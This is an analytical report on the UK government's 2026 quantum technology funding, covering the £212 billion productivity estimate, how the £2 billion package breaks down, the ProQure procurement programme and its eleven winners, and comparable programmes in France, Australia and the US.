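These ratios are not strictly comparable, because a company's revenue is larger than its GVA. If the industry's GVA were half its revenue, £3.8 billion of GVA would mean £7.6 billion of sales, and the ratio would fall from 56 to 28. BCG also counts suppliers worldwide, whereas the ratio of 56 compares British users with British suppliers only. The forecasts are for different years, and BCG's "economic value" may include things that GDP does not.

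At BCG's ratio, a £212 billion gain would mean paying suppliers about £42 billion a year. British quantum companies would have sales of only about £7.6 billion, some of them from exports. So British firms would either rent most of their quantum computing from foreign suppliers or pay far less for it than BCG's ratio implies.

### Whether the gains depend on British machines

The UK could get most of the productivity gain by using foreign quantum computers. AstraZeneca, a British drug company, is already working with IBM and the Hartree Centre to see whether quantum computing can improve molecular modelling, according to Innovation News Network's *Quantum computing*. The UK government's literature review, *Impact of tech diffusion on growth and productivity*, found that openness to trade encourages firms to adopt technology and so raises productivity.

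The gain would be somewhat smaller if UK users rented foreign machines, because rent paid to a foreign supplier doesn't count towards UK GDP. In BCG's forecast, suppliers' revenue equals about a fifth of the total value. If the same share of the UK's gain went abroad, and Oxford Economics had not already subtracted it, the UK would keep about £170 billion of the £212 billion.

The jobs estimate depends much more on location. Nearly all of the 126,100 jobs would come from companies developing, building and maintaining quantum computers in the UK. A foreign company that installed a machine in Britain would need some local staff to run it. A machine in New York that British firms used over the internet would support hardly any British jobs, however much it raised their productivity.

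Oxford Economics argues that government support is crucial to the wider benefits and to the industry's ability to compete. According to IBM's press release on the findings, the UK has more quantum start-ups than any other country in Europe, but its funding per hardware company is a tenth of that in major competitors such as France and Australia. Without more funding, the UK could lose its early lead.

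There are good arguments for extending this to the productivity gain. Useful machines will be scarce at first, and their owners may serve domestic customers first. Governments may also restrict access for security reasons. The UK limits exports of quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, as Marks & Clerk noted. Armed forces are unlikely to run secret calculations on a machine that another country controls. Firms that work closely with developers may also learn sooner which problems are worth trying. But a foreign-built machine in Britain would provide many of these advantages, and so would guaranteed hours on one abroad, except for the most sensitive work. Support for British manufacturers is therefore easier to justify on grounds of jobs and security than productivity.

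Public money could help most with productivity by preparing firms to use the machines. On Oxford Economics' figures, even a small speed-up would justify the spending. Getting the gains six years earlier is worth roughly £760 billion, or about £127 billion for each year saved. Discounted to 2026 at the Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent, that is about £78 billion a year. Spending £2 billion would then be worthwhile if it brought the gains forward by about ten days, or by three months if the gains were only a tenth as large. Almost any quantum programme would pass that test, so the £212 billion figure is no guide to which ones ministers should fund. They need evidence that a particular project would get British firms using quantum computers sooner than they otherwise would.

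## What the £2bn package pays for

Up to half of the £2 billion is for buying large quantum computers, mostly after 2030. Just over £1 billion is for research, business grants, skills and facilities between April 2026 and March 2030. The government had announced that money before Reeves gave the Mais lecture.

### How the budget lines fit together

*UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* lists seven sums under the heading of "over £1 billion". They add up to £1.35 billion because some are parts of others. The release doesn't state which, but you can mostly work it out from the amounts.

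| Purpose | Amount | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Buying large quantum computers | up to £1bn | Half of the £2bn |
| Everything else, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | over £1bn | The other half |
| Quantum computing | over £500m | Part of "everything else" |
| Sensing, navigation, skills and infrastructure | over £400m | Part of "everything else" |
| Sensing and navigation | £205m | Part of the £400m |
| Networking | £125m | Almost certainly part of the £400m |
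| Infrastructure | £90m | Part of the £400m |
| Skills and commercialisation | £20m | Part of the £400m |
| Five research hubs | £13.8m | Unclear |
| Quantum Software Lab, TechFirst internships | no sum given | Unclear |

The department described the "over £400 million" as money for sensing and navigation, and for the skills and infrastructure to bring them to market. But the separate sums for those purposes come to only £315 million. Adding the £125 million for networking brings the total to £440 million, so the "over £400 million" must include networking, though the description doesn't mention it.

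Adding the £500 million for computing brings the total to £940 million. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives the full four-year quantum budget as £1,013 million. The published figures don't fully explain the £73 million difference, though there is no sign that any money is missing. The £13.8 million for the hubs may account for some of it, and the computing figure, given as "over £500 million", could easily be £550 million.

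*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* is the only source that mentions £12 million promised for a centre to teach quantum researchers how to turn their work into products. This is probably part of the £20 million for skills and commercialisation. If so, £8 million is left for everything else under that heading.

### How much of the money was new

The government launched the National Quantum Technologies Programme in 2014 and backed it with £1 billion. By 2023, one of its schemes for industry had awarded more than £174 million to 139 projects, about £1.25 million each, according to the UK government's *National Quantum Strategy Technical Annexes*.

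In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a National Quantum Strategy, which promised another £2.5 billion over the ten years from 2024. Ministers hoped this would attract at least £1 billion of extra private investment, according to the UK government's *New technologies on show at Quantum Showcase*. They also set targets for 2033, such as raising the UK's share of the world quantum market from about 9 to 15 per cent. Officials calculated the 9 per cent from estimated sales of $72 million by British companies, out of $816.5 million worldwide.

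The £2.5 billion promised in 2023 is separate from the £2.5 billion for AI and quantum that the Treasury announced on the day of the lecture. The identical figures and the overlap between other announcements make it hard to tell what was new.

| Date | Announcement | Amount | Overlap with the March 2026 package |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | National Quantum Strategy | £2.5bn over ten years from 2024 | Not stated in the March releases |
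| June 2025 | Industrial Strategy | £670m for quantum computing | The £500m for computing |
| December 2025 | UKRI's budget | £1,013m over four years | The whole of the "over £1bn" |
| March 2026 | Purchase of large computers | up to £1bn | New |

The June 2025 money included a ten-year settlement for the NQCC, according to the centre's *UK government announces £670 m for quantum computing*. According to techUK's *How the UK is backing quantum* (2025), over £500 million of it was for the four years from 2026–27. The March package gives the same amount to computing over the same four years, so this is almost certainly the same money.

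UKRI published its budget for all quantum technologies in December 2025, three months before the lecture. The £1 billion that Lord Vallance described to the House of Lords in February was presumably the same money. WiredGov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026), published on the day of the lecture, acknowledged that UKRI had announced the money in December. The department's own press release did not mention this and included the money among "the investments announced today".

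The purchase of up to £1 billion is therefore the only large new commitment. Vallance cited it as an example of having "gone further and faster" in the past year in his foreword to the UK government's June 2026 update of its sector plan. The department also called the £13.8 million for the hubs "extra", but did not say whether it was on top of UKRI's £1,013 million.

The money isn't new, but it does increase annual spending. The government spent £121 million on quantum in 2025–26, according to the UK government's *Government support to get quantum to work faster*, and UKRI's quantum budget averages £253 million a year, more than twice as much. In its 2023 strategy, the government had promised an average of £250 million a year from 2024, so the new budget brings spending up to the promised rate two years late.

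Whether the computer purchase adds to the 2023 promise depends on research spending after 2030. Spending so far (excluding 2024–25), UKRI's four-year budget and a full £1 billion for computers come to about £2.1 billion. If later governments also keep research spending at £253 million a year until 2034, the total will be about £3.1 billion, well above the £2.5 billion Sunak's government promised. If they cut research to pay for the computers, the total could end up close to £2.5 billion, and the March announcement would have added almost nothing.

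The current spending review sets budgets only up to March 2030, so most of the money for buying computers will have to come from budgets that ministers have not yet set. That money is therefore much less certain than the four-year research budget.

### The five research hubs

Each hub is a partnership of universities and companies that works on one part of the field. If the hubs share the £13.8 million equally, each will get about £2.8 million.

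| Hub | Led from | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| QCi3 | Oxford | Computing, including ways to link quantum computers |
| Q-BIOMED | University College London and Cambridge | Medical sensors |
| QuSIT | Birmingham | Sensing, imaging and timing |
| QEPNT | Glasgow | Navigation and timing |
| IQN | Heriot-Watt | Networks |

The hubs also create companies. QuSIT has produced 14, and researchers at Birmingham founded one called Delta g. It is developing a sensor that finds tunnels and buried objects by measuring gravity. A tunnel contains less mass than solid ground, so gravity is slightly weaker above it. The sensor drops two clouds of atoms, one above the other, and compares how they fall. Passing traffic shakes both clouds equally, so the vibration cancels out and only the difference in gravity remains. Engineers could use it to check a building site without digging.

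In November 2025, Delta g received £1.36 million from Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business research. Its sensor project was one of 14 that shared about £14.8 million. These grants came before the March package, whose £205 million for sensing and navigation could pay for about 14 more rounds of the same size.

### Brain scanners

Innovate UK gave the largest of the 14 grants, £1.49 million, to Cerca Magnetics to design a quantum brain scanner for diagnosing epilepsy. Active brain cells produce magnetic fields around a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's. Most hospital scanners that can detect these fields use superconducting sensors, which need liquid-helium cooling and sit inside a rigid helmet. The patient has to keep still, which is difficult for a young child and impossible during many seizures.

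Each sensor in a quantum scanner contains a small cell of warm gas. A laser lines up the atoms, and a magnetic field from the brain turns them slightly, which changes how much of the laser light gets through. Because the sensors need no extreme cooling, they fit into a lightweight helmet that moves with the head. Researchers can record brain activity while patients move freely, as described in Q-BIOMED's *UK Government announces major funding boost for quantum technologies*.

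The scanners are probably the part of the package closest to helping the public, because companies already sell them for research. The remaining work is mostly clinical. Doctors need trials showing that the scanners locate the source of seizures better than existing equipment, and the NHS has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

### Navigation without satellites

Monirail, which makes railway monitoring equipment, received £1.26 million to develop a quantum navigation system for the London Underground, where satellite signals don't reach. The system measures the train's acceleration and uses it to calculate the train's speed and then the distance it has travelled.

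Small errors grow quickly with this method. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount a, the calculated position will be wrong by ½at² after time t. An error of one millionth of the acceleration due to gravity puts the position out by about 64 metres after an hour, and an error 100 times as large puts it out by more than six kilometres.

Ordinary sensors drift because their mechanical parts wear and change with temperature. A quantum sensor measures the motion of a cloud of very cold atoms instead, and atoms of the same kind are always identical. It is difficult to make the lasers and vacuum chamber small and tough enough for a moving train. Railways are still a sensible place to start, because a train has plenty of room for equipment and its position is limited to the track, which helps correct errors. Ships and aircraft need the technology more but don't have that constraint.

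Several of the 14 grants were for quantum clocks, as a backup to the time signals that satellites provide.

### Secure networks

The main technical problem for the £125 million networking programme is distance. Over 100 kilometres, glass fibre absorbs or scatters about 99 per cent of the light particles that carry the quantum states. An ordinary amplifier can't replace them, because it's impossible to copy an unknown quantum state exactly.

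One way round this is to send the light through space, where almost nothing absorbs it. The UK and Singapore built a satellite called SpeQtre, due for launch in November 2025, to test whether two distant ground stations could set up a shared encryption key this way. Innovate UK has also put nearly £3.5 million into a joint competition with Canada for quantum links on land or through space.

The case for public money is weaker for quantum links than for sensors. The new mathematical encryption that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to adopt by 2035 also protects against quantum computers, and it runs on existing networks. Quantum links would have to offer enough extra security to justify the special equipment they need. Their more important use may be to join small quantum computers into a larger one, but that is further away.

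### Software, skills and components

The Quantum Software Lab in Edinburgh looks for uses for quantum computers in fields such as finance, drug discovery and manufacturing. Elham Kashefi, who leads the lab and is also the NQCC's chief scientist, said the lab would use the new support to set up a "Full-Stack Feedback Loop". Researchers, computer makers and companies with problems to solve will work together on the national programme's prototype machines, and what they learn from running software will influence the design of later hardware.

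The £212 billion estimate depends heavily on finding new uses for quantum technology, but the department didn't publish how much funding the lab would get. Some of the £500 million for computing will also help companies develop applications, but there is no published split between software and hardware.

TechFirst, the government's technology skills programme, will offer up to 100 fully funded internships at quantum companies. That is a useful number for an industry that had roughly 1,050 direct jobs in 2023, but it is very small compared with the 30,000 in the most optimistic forecast for 2045. The larger skills problem is a shortage of people with years of training, which internships can't solve quickly.

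The £90 million for infrastructure, about £22 million a year for the whole country, pays for facilities that companies can share. Dame Frances Saunders, who chaired the Royal Academy of Engineering's working group on quantum infrastructure, welcomed the money but warned that it would need to be "targeted and sustained" to make a material difference.

Innovate UK opened a £33 million competition in June 2026 for components of fault-tolerant quantum computers. The rules are in its *Scaling performance of quantum computing hardware*. Each project can request between £1 million and £3.5 million, so the money would cover 10 to 33 projects. Small companies can claim up to 70 per cent of their costs and large ones up to half. Innovate UK told applicants to expect about a 30 per cent chance of success.

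The competition is for any type of qubit, but applicants must address at least one of four problems:

- keeping error rates below the threshold across a whole set of qubits
- controlling large numbers of qubits
- processing error checks quickly enough
- connecting separate modules into one computer

Wiring is an example of the second problem. In many superconducting computers, each qubit has its own cables running into a refrigerator colder than outer space. Engineers can wire a hundred qubits this way, but not the tens of thousands or more that most designs for simulating FeMoco would need. A company might propose a chip that works inside the refrigerator and controls many qubits through a few cables.

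These are the right problems to solve for building bigger machines. The timing makes sense because projects start in January 2027 and must finish by the end of 2029, just before the government plans to buy large machines. But £33 million is small for four hard engineering problems across at least five types of qubit.

### New ministers and a new department

Healey has replaced Reeves, but Kendall's post was abolished along with the technology department. Jonathan Reynolds is business secretary again, with science added to the job (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*), so he is the cabinet minister responsible for quantum. Chris McDonald has replaced Vallance as science minister.

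Burnham divided the old department's work among three others, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The expanded business department took on science and emerging technologies and was asked to support companies from early research to large-scale production, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

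This has advantages for quantum companies, because the department that funds their research now also handles trade and industrial policy and has closer links with the British Business Bank, which helps growing firms raise money. The disadvantage is that AI and quantum, which Reeves had announced as a single package, now belong to different departments. Secure networks also depend on telecoms companies, which deal mainly with a third department.

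### Contracts and cuts since March

The largest award since March is the first phase of ProQure, in which eleven companies will share more than £140 million. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced it on 5 December. The department described the £1 billion as the budget for a later purchase, which suggests that the £140 million comes from the £500 million for computing. If the £33 million competition does too, the government has now committed about a third of that £500 million. Very little of this money can have reached companies yet, because the ProQure contracts were only just being awarded and the competition's projects had not begun.

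The rest of the four-year budget is less secure than it was in March. In June the government decided to cut every department's capital budget by 1 per cent over four years to help pay for defence. Healey's first Budget, on 28 October, took another 1 per cent from each of the three years from 2027–28. Both cuts apply to research, which counts as capital spending. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimated that the business department would lose around £1 billion from a four-year capital budget of £62 billion, most of which goes to UKRI.

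Ministers hadn't decided by then which programmes would lose money. If quantum took an equal share of the cuts, it would lose about £18 million of its £1,013 million, assuming spending is the same each year. That is more than the extra money for all five research hubs. The actual loss could be zero or much larger, because a department can protect some programmes by cutting others more deeply. Grants that UKRI hasn't yet awarded are the easiest to cut, and Innovate UK's rules for the £33 million competition allow it to withdraw funding without notice if the government drops its commitment.

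Quantum could also gain from the Budget. Healey announced that UKRI would concentrate £1 billion on "big bets" in priority clusters around the country, in line with the Industrial Strategy, which lists quantum among its priority technologies. This £1 billion is separate from both halves of the quantum package. It also adds nothing to UKRI's budget, and Coe expects UKRI to find most of it by relabelling and refining existing programmes. Quantum companies in a priority cluster might receive more, but other research or quantum companies elsewhere would then receive less. Coe doesn't expect details of the cuts until the 2027 spending review, which may also be the first to set budgets for the years when the government plans to buy its quantum computers.

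## How the ProQure procurement programme works

The government has promised to buy large quantum computers, but so far it has ordered only research and prototypes. ProQure starts with two phases of development contracts. A separate purchase is supposed to follow, but winning an early contract does not guarantee a sale. The UK Government's *Contracts for Innovation* sets out the terms of phase 1 and a few details of what comes later.

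| Stage | Money | Planned dates | What companies must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | up to £14m each | October 2026 to September 2028 | A working testbed and a plan for a larger machine |
| Phase 2 | up to £75m each | None given | A complete computer for "high impact practical applications" |
| Purchase | up to £1bn in total | "beyond 2030" | Large-scale quantum computers |

### What phase 1 requires

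Each company has 18 to 24 months to improve its hardware and software and to build a working prototype, called a testbed. Experienced outside users must be able to run their own programs on the testbed, and a live dashboard must show how well it is working. It has to be ready before July 2028, three months before the phase ends, so that independent assessors have time to measure it.

The published terms set no minimum number of qubits and no maximum error rate. Applicants propose their own measurable targets, and Innovate UK writes the agreed ones into the contract. This makes sense when the machines are so different, because a target that suits a machine using charged atoms might be meaningless for one using particles of light. But a company could meet a modest target and still be far behind its rivals. Comparing the companies therefore depends on the independent tests, for which UKRI has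 given £20 million to the NQCC and the Quantum Software Lab. A measure that works for every type of machine, such as the size of program each can run, would be more useful than eleven separate lists of milestones.

The government covers all of a company's eligible costs, whereas small companies in the £33 million components competition can claim at most 70 per cent. However, the £14 million includes VAT, so a VAT-registered company can do at most about £11.7 million of work. The company can't add a profit, and Innovate UK pays every three months for milestones already completed. A company that spread £11.7 million evenly over two years would have to spend nearly £1.5 million before its first payment, so a start-up still needs investors. Companies keep the intellectual property they create but must grant the government some royalty-free licences.

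### How Innovate UK chose the companies

Five independent assessors scored each application on the technology, the work plan, the team, the costs and the likely market. Innovate UK then invited the best applicants to an interview, and the interview score replaced the written one. The interview consisted of a presentation of up to 40 minutes and up to 70 minutes of questions.

A high score did not guarantee a contract, because Innovate UK wanted a mix of technologies, locations and stages of development, which it calls a portfolio approach. Suppose four companies each have a one in five chance of building a useful machine. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If all four use the same kind of qubit and one unsolved problem would stop them all, it could be as low as 20 per cent. The probability for real companies is somewhere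 in between, since different designs still share some problems, such as processing error checks quickly enough. So it can be sensible to choose a lower-scoring computer that works in a different way over the third-best superconducting one.

After the award, assessors judge progress on how well the project fits the government's quantum computing mission, how reliably the company delivers, and the balance of its scientific, technical, industrial and commercial results. These criteria have no published weights, so a company can't tell from them whether excellent physics would count for more than having many customers.

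### Why the contracts are for research

Public bodies making large purchases normally have to follow detailed rules on advertising and competition. The Procurement Act 2023 exempts contracts for research and development services if they are meant to benefit the public and do not also provide goods or building works. The exemption covers making and testing prototypes, but not making manufacturing tools or developing industrial processes for mass production.

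Innovate UK runs phase 1 under the exemption. Its competition rules require at least half of each contract's value to be "directly and exclusively" for research and development, which excludes making products in quantity or making slight changes to existing ones. The exemption itself does not set the 50 per cent threshold.

The exemption may become a problem as the machines get closer to production. The UK Government's *Guidance* on the Act says that the exemption doesn't cover prototypes built to develop a manufacturing process. Yet the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote in a December press release that the phase 1 companies would scale up the "manufacturing processes" needed for the next generation of quantum computers. The contracts may not cover that work, which the companies could fund with other money. Phase 2, however, is explicitly about "advanced production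 readiness", so it may need a different legal basis. The guidance mentions a provision for awarding prototype contracts directly, which covers more kinds of development.

The government could also have combined research and purchase in one procurement. According to the guidance, a public body that wants to pay for development and then buy the product can use the Act's competitive flexible procedure. That would have given companies a clearer route to a sale, but ministers would have had to decide much sooner what to buy. By choosing the research exemption, the government could postpone that decision and left the companies with more of the risk.

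### Phase 2 and the timetable

Only companies that pass the phase 1 assessments can apply for phase 2. If all eleven received the full £75 million, the total would be £825 million, far more than the government has set aside. If phase 1 and the components competition are both funded from the £500 million for quantum computing, about £327 million would be left. That would pay for four £75 million contracts at most, and probably fewer, because the same budget supports the NQCC and other projects. Phase 2 may run past March 2030, so some of the money could come from the next spending review.

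The timetable is tight too. If phase 2 starts as soon as phase 1 ends and also takes up to two years, it will finish around September 2030. The phase 1 competition took more than eight months from opening to the announcement of the winners. If the purchase took as long, the government would sign contracts in mid-2031, and the suppliers would then have to build and install the machines. The NQCC's date of 2031 for computers capable of a billion operations therefore looks optimistic unless the government starts buying before phase 2 is over. The "early 2030s" date that Kendall promised Parliament is still achievable if there are no long delays.

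### How the terms differ from the promise

In the Mais lecture, Reeves said the government would buy from the first UK companies to make quantum computers at commercial scale. However, under the phase 1 terms, the competition "does not involve the purchase of any solution", and winning it gives no company "automatic eligibility" for a later competition.

The later purchase would be a separate and "possibly competitive" exercise, so companies outside ProQure could presumably bid, including some that lost in phase 1. Kendall describes the government inviting "the most promising companies" to deliver larger machines, which is closer to a selection than a race. Ministers haven't defined "commercial scale", so companies can't know in advance what they have to achieve to qualify.

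It is also unclear what counts as a UK company. UKRI invited companies "from across the globe" to take part in ProQure. Phase 1 is open to foreign organisations if they do most of the work in the UK, have the resources to operate and maintain a complete system there, and develop UK suppliers. Kendall's promise that the systems would be "developed, built and rolled out in Britain" covers where the work happens but doesn't require the companies to be British-owned.

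If ministers wanted to reserve the £1 billion for British-owned companies, trade law could stop them. The UK belongs to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members open many of their public contracts to one another's companies. The agreement has an exception for national security, but under the government's guidance, public bodies can't use the Act's own security exemption to gain an economic advantage. A computer for the intelligence agencies would probably qualify, but the exemption would be harder to justify for one that drug companies and universities shared. Reeves seemed aware of this difficulty in her lecture. She promised guidance on how to apply national security exemptions in critical sectors, and said ministers would not be "agnostic about where things are made and who makes them".

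### How binding the £1 billion is

The £1 billion is a statement of intent. The phase 1 terms set "an available budget of up to £1 billion", which is a maximum with no minimum. Most of the funding would have to come from a spending review that has not taken place. No company has a contract that entitles it to any of the money, so a future government could cancel the purchase without breaking any agreement.

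Even phase 1 funding was not guaranteed. Innovate UK reserved the right to move funds between phases, and to revoke a funding decision without notice if the government withdrew its commitment. Companies have more security once both sides have signed a contract, although they are still paid only for completed milestones.

Governments can make firmer promises than this. In energy, a government-owned company signs contracts of 15 years or more that guarantee wind farms a price for their electricity, and later ministers can't cancel them at will. A similar contract for quantum computers would need a price, a deadline and a test for the machine to pass. Writing one in 2026 would be difficult, since nobody has built a machine of the required size. The government could still publish a provisional specification and a minimum budget before phase 2, when it will know much more about what the companies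 can do.

### The first eleven companies

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the winners on 5 December 2026. Innovate UK had planned up to ten contracts but awarded eleven, worth more than £140 million in total. The average contract is worth at least £12.7 million, close to the maximum. Companies marked "yes" in the table also won a contract in an earlier NQCC testbed competition, and the last column gives their stage in a US programme that evaluates quantum computers.

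| Company | Type of qubit | NQCC testbed contract in 2024 | Stage in the US programme, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegiq | Particles of light | yes | not listed |
| Diraq | Electron spins in silicon | no | C, the last |
| ORCA Computing | Particles of light | yes | not listed |
| Quantinuum | Charged atoms | no | B |
| Quantum Motion | Electron spins in silicon | yes | B |

The other six winners share the rest of the money. Aegiq, from Sheffield, plans a prototype made of modular chips that a factory can produce repeatedly and join into larger systems (Woollacott, 2026, *Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment*). Diraq, an Australian company, is setting up an error-correction testbed that outside researchers can use.

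Quantinuum (2026) said its contract was to advance fault-tolerant quantum computing. Its machines use electric fields to move charged atoms between zones of a chip, so they can bring any two qubits together for an operation. Moving the atoms takes time, which is one reason these machines are much slower than superconducting computers.

Quantum Motion, based in London, is building a silicon quantum computer and will explore uses in new materials and batteries. Each of its qubits is the spin of an electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet pointing up or down. Chip factories already put billions of transistors on a piece of silicon, so they might one day fit a very large number of these qubits on one too. But no two transistors are exactly alike, so engineers have to tune each qubit separately. The chip also has to stay extremely cold.

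ORCA, also in London, will connect its light-based computer to the UK's supercomputer network. An ordinary computer could then send it one part of a calculation and use the answer in the next step. Researchers can learn a lot from this about software and scheduling, even if the quantum part is no faster. ORCA's own forecast is that its machines will have a "meaningful impact" on AI and logistics within one or two years.

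The announcement came 11 weeks after the planned award date of 17 September. The technology department ran the competition with Innovate UK until Burnham merged the department into the business department, which may have contributed to the delay. Projects were due to start on 1 October. If they start on 1 January 2027 and the final deadlines stay the same, companies will have 21 months instead of 24, and 18 months to get their testbeds running.

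### What the 2024 testbed competition delivered

The NQCC had already tried this approach on a smaller scale. In 2024 seven companies won contracts from a £30 million programme, an average of £4.3 million each, to build testbeds at its site in Oxfordshire by March 2025. NQCC's *Science Minister Andrew Griffith announces the results of the £30m quantum computing testbed competition* lists the winners:

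- Aegiq and ORCA, using particles of light
- Infleqtion and QuEra, using uncharged atoms
- Oxford Ionics, using charged atoms
- Quantum Motion, using electron spins in silicon
- Rigetti, using 24 superconducting qubits

The centre received at least some of the machines. ORCA installed its second-generation system there, and Oxford Ionics provided a testbed that now belongs to IonQ. Infleqtion delivered a 100-qubit computer, which the government announced in March 2026, a year after the competition's deadline. It may not have been the company's first machine at the centre. According to the NQCC, the competition also led Infleqtion, QuEra and Rigetti to expand at Harwell, the science campus where the centre is based.

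The NQCC learned from this work how to install and measure very different machines side by side, although the work did not produce a commercially useful computer and was never meant to. The NQCC will need that experience for ProQure, where it expects to help the government narrow down the types of hardware and the suppliers. But it works closely with several of the companies it will be judging, including Aegiq, ORCA and Quantum Motion. Publishing the test results would make it easier for outsiders to trust the choice.

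### What a promised purchase does for investors

A promised purchase can attract private money because it makes success more profitable. Suppose investors are considering putting £100 million into a company with a one in five chance of building a large quantum computer. If it succeeds, the investors will get £400 million, in today's money, from sales to private customers. The expected return is £80 million, so they refuse. If the government promises to buy a machine, and the sale would add £150 million in profit, the expected return rises to £110 million and the investment makes sense. The government pays nothing for the machine if the company fails.

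The promise works only if investors believe it. If they see an even chance that a future government will cancel the purchase, they will count the extra profit as £75 million. Their expected return then falls to £95 million, and they again refuse to invest. In this example, the government would get no extra private investment even if it intended to buy the machine.

The NQCC calls the £1 billion an "advanced market commitment". The best-known example dates from 2009, when six donors, including the UK and the Gates Foundation, legally committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They fixed the prices and published a specification, and the World Bank guaranteed the money, so manufacturers knew what to make and what they would earn. The specification was much easier to write because the vaccines were nearly ready. ProQure's purchase has no price, no detailed specification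 and no guarantee, so investors should value it at much less than £1 billion.

The planned purchase could still matter to British companies. The NQCC says UK quantum start-ups have raised just over £1 billion in private capital so far, about the same amount as the purchase. In a February House of Lords debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Vallance said procurement would help keep companies in the UK and aimed to unlock far more capital than the government "could or should give". Nu Quantum, which makes links between quantum processors, says having the government as first buyer "sends a very strong signal to the markets".

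Nu Quantum has an interest in government spending, but ORCA has some evidence from sales. It sold its first-generation computer to the Ministry of Defence in 2022 and says this led to nine more installations worldwide. A large industrial customer has since adopted the model ORCA installed at the NQCC. Both companies made these comments to NSSIF, the government's investment fund for security technologies, which has invested in them. ORCA might have found some of those customers anyway. Its experience also shows the value of the government paying for a machine and taking delivery of it, which it has not promised any company under ProQure.

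### The risk of choosing a design too early

Britain has backed an immature technology before. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design, for its next nuclear power stations after running only a small prototype. The first station it ordered, Dungeness B, first generated electricity in 1983, more than a decade late.

ProQure reduces this risk by testing several designs before the government buys anything. Marin Ivezic, a quantum technology consultant, praised this approach in PostQuantum's *UK Commits £2 Billion to Quantum Technologies, Launches First-of-Its-Kind Procurement Programme* (2026), but warned of a substantial gap between a laboratory demonstration and a machine that a supplier can maintain as national infrastructure.

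The best small prototype also may not be the easiest to enlarge. Charged atoms, for example, have very low error rates today, but silicon qubits might be easier to manufacture in large numbers. In 2028 assessors will probably be comparing machines with tens or hundreds of physical qubits, whereas most designs for simulating FeMoco need at least 89,000. If the government relied mainly on test results, it would favour the technology that was most mature in 2028, so it also has to judge the companies' plans for larger machines, which are much harder to verify.

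Buying early has another drawback, because the machines are improving quickly. IBM plans for its 2033 computer to run programs ten times as long as its 2029 one can. A government that spent the whole £1 billion on the earlier generation could soon own outdated machines. It could reduce that risk by spreading its purchases over several years or by paying for computing time instead of hardware, but smaller orders would be less help to a company that needs money to build a factory.

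Waiting to choose between the companies also has a drawback, because the longer the government supports them all, the less it can give to the best. Eleven companies are sharing about £140 million, and some may each need several times that total to build a full machine.

### Whether the UK was the first country to do this

In March 2026 the government made several versions of its claim to a world first in quantum computing. The headline of *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* called the UK the "first country in the world to roll out Quantum computers at scale", though no country had done so. The text claimed more narrowly that the UK was the first to commit to "an advanced procurement" of large machines on its own soil by the early 2030s. Three other countries had started comparable programmes two years earlier.

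| Programme | Start | Public money | Companies | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROQCIMA, France | March 2024 | up to €500m initially | Five French companies, later three and then two | Two prototypes by 2032 |
| PsiQuantum deal, Australia | 2024 | A$940m | One, without a public tender | A stake in the company and a machine in Australia |
| Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, US | mid-2024 | up to $300m per company in the last stage | More than 20 evaluated | An independent assessment, with no purchase |
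| ProQure, UK | March 2026 | over £140m so far, up to £1bn later | Eleven so far | Testbeds, then possibly large machines |

France's Proqcima programme is the most similar to ProQure. The French defence ministry signed framework agreements with Alice & Bob, C12, Pasqal, Quandela and Quobly (Ministère des Armées, *Lancement du programme Proqcima et notification d’accords-cadres pour le développement d’ordinateurs quantiques*, 2024). The ministry said it was too early to know which companies would succeed, so it planned to keep three after four years and two after eight. The target was two prototypes with 128 logical qubits by 2032, followed by industrial machines with 2,048.

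In May 2026 France doubled the contract funding for the next two phases and raised the 2032 target to 1,024 logical qubits, according to the French government's *Souveraineté technologique* (2026). One method needs a similar number, 1,137, for the smaller FeMoco model, although a machine also has to run long enough without an error. French companies therefore know much more precisely than British ones what their government wants, and when. But PROQCIMA pays for development and, like ProQure's early phases, does not guarantee a large purchase afterwards. France is now pressing for European countries to buy quantum computers jointly under a planned EU law, the Quantum Act.

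Australia took a much bigger risk on a single design. The federal and Queensland governments each put about A$470 million into PsiQuantum, a Californian company whose design uses particles of light, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Delivering a Future Made in Australia with 400 new technology jobs in Brisbane*. The total, roughly £480 million, is more than three times what all eleven ProQure companies will share. Critics objected that there was no public tender and that interested companies had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

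PsiQuantum originally expected to have a fault-tolerant computer running near Brisbane by the end of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics. It broke ground only in 2026, and its main cooling plant is due in the second half of 2027, according to The Next Web's *PsiQuantum breaks ground in Australia*. The company has given no new completion date. Australia may still get a large machine before the UK does, but it would find it much harder to switch if another design proves better.

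In the American programme, the defence research agency DARPA doesn't buy a computer but pays companies to prove that, by 2033, their designs could be worth more than they cost to run. Companies can receive up to $1 million for a concept, $15 million for a development plan and $300 million for the final stage, in which DARPA checks whether the machine can be built and will work as intended. The last sum, about £230 million, is three times the maximum for ProQure's phase 2. Six companies were in the final stage in October 2026, including Diraq, IBM, IonQ and PsiQuantum. DARPA doesn't rank companies against one another, and any number of them can pass or fail.

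DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It argues that the companies face different obstacles, so if one fails, others could still succeed. This assessment is some of the best support for the 2035 date behind the £212 billion estimate, because DARPA has examined many companies' plans in detail and set up the programme to test their claims. However, "more likely than not" still leaves a large chance that no company will succeed by 2033.

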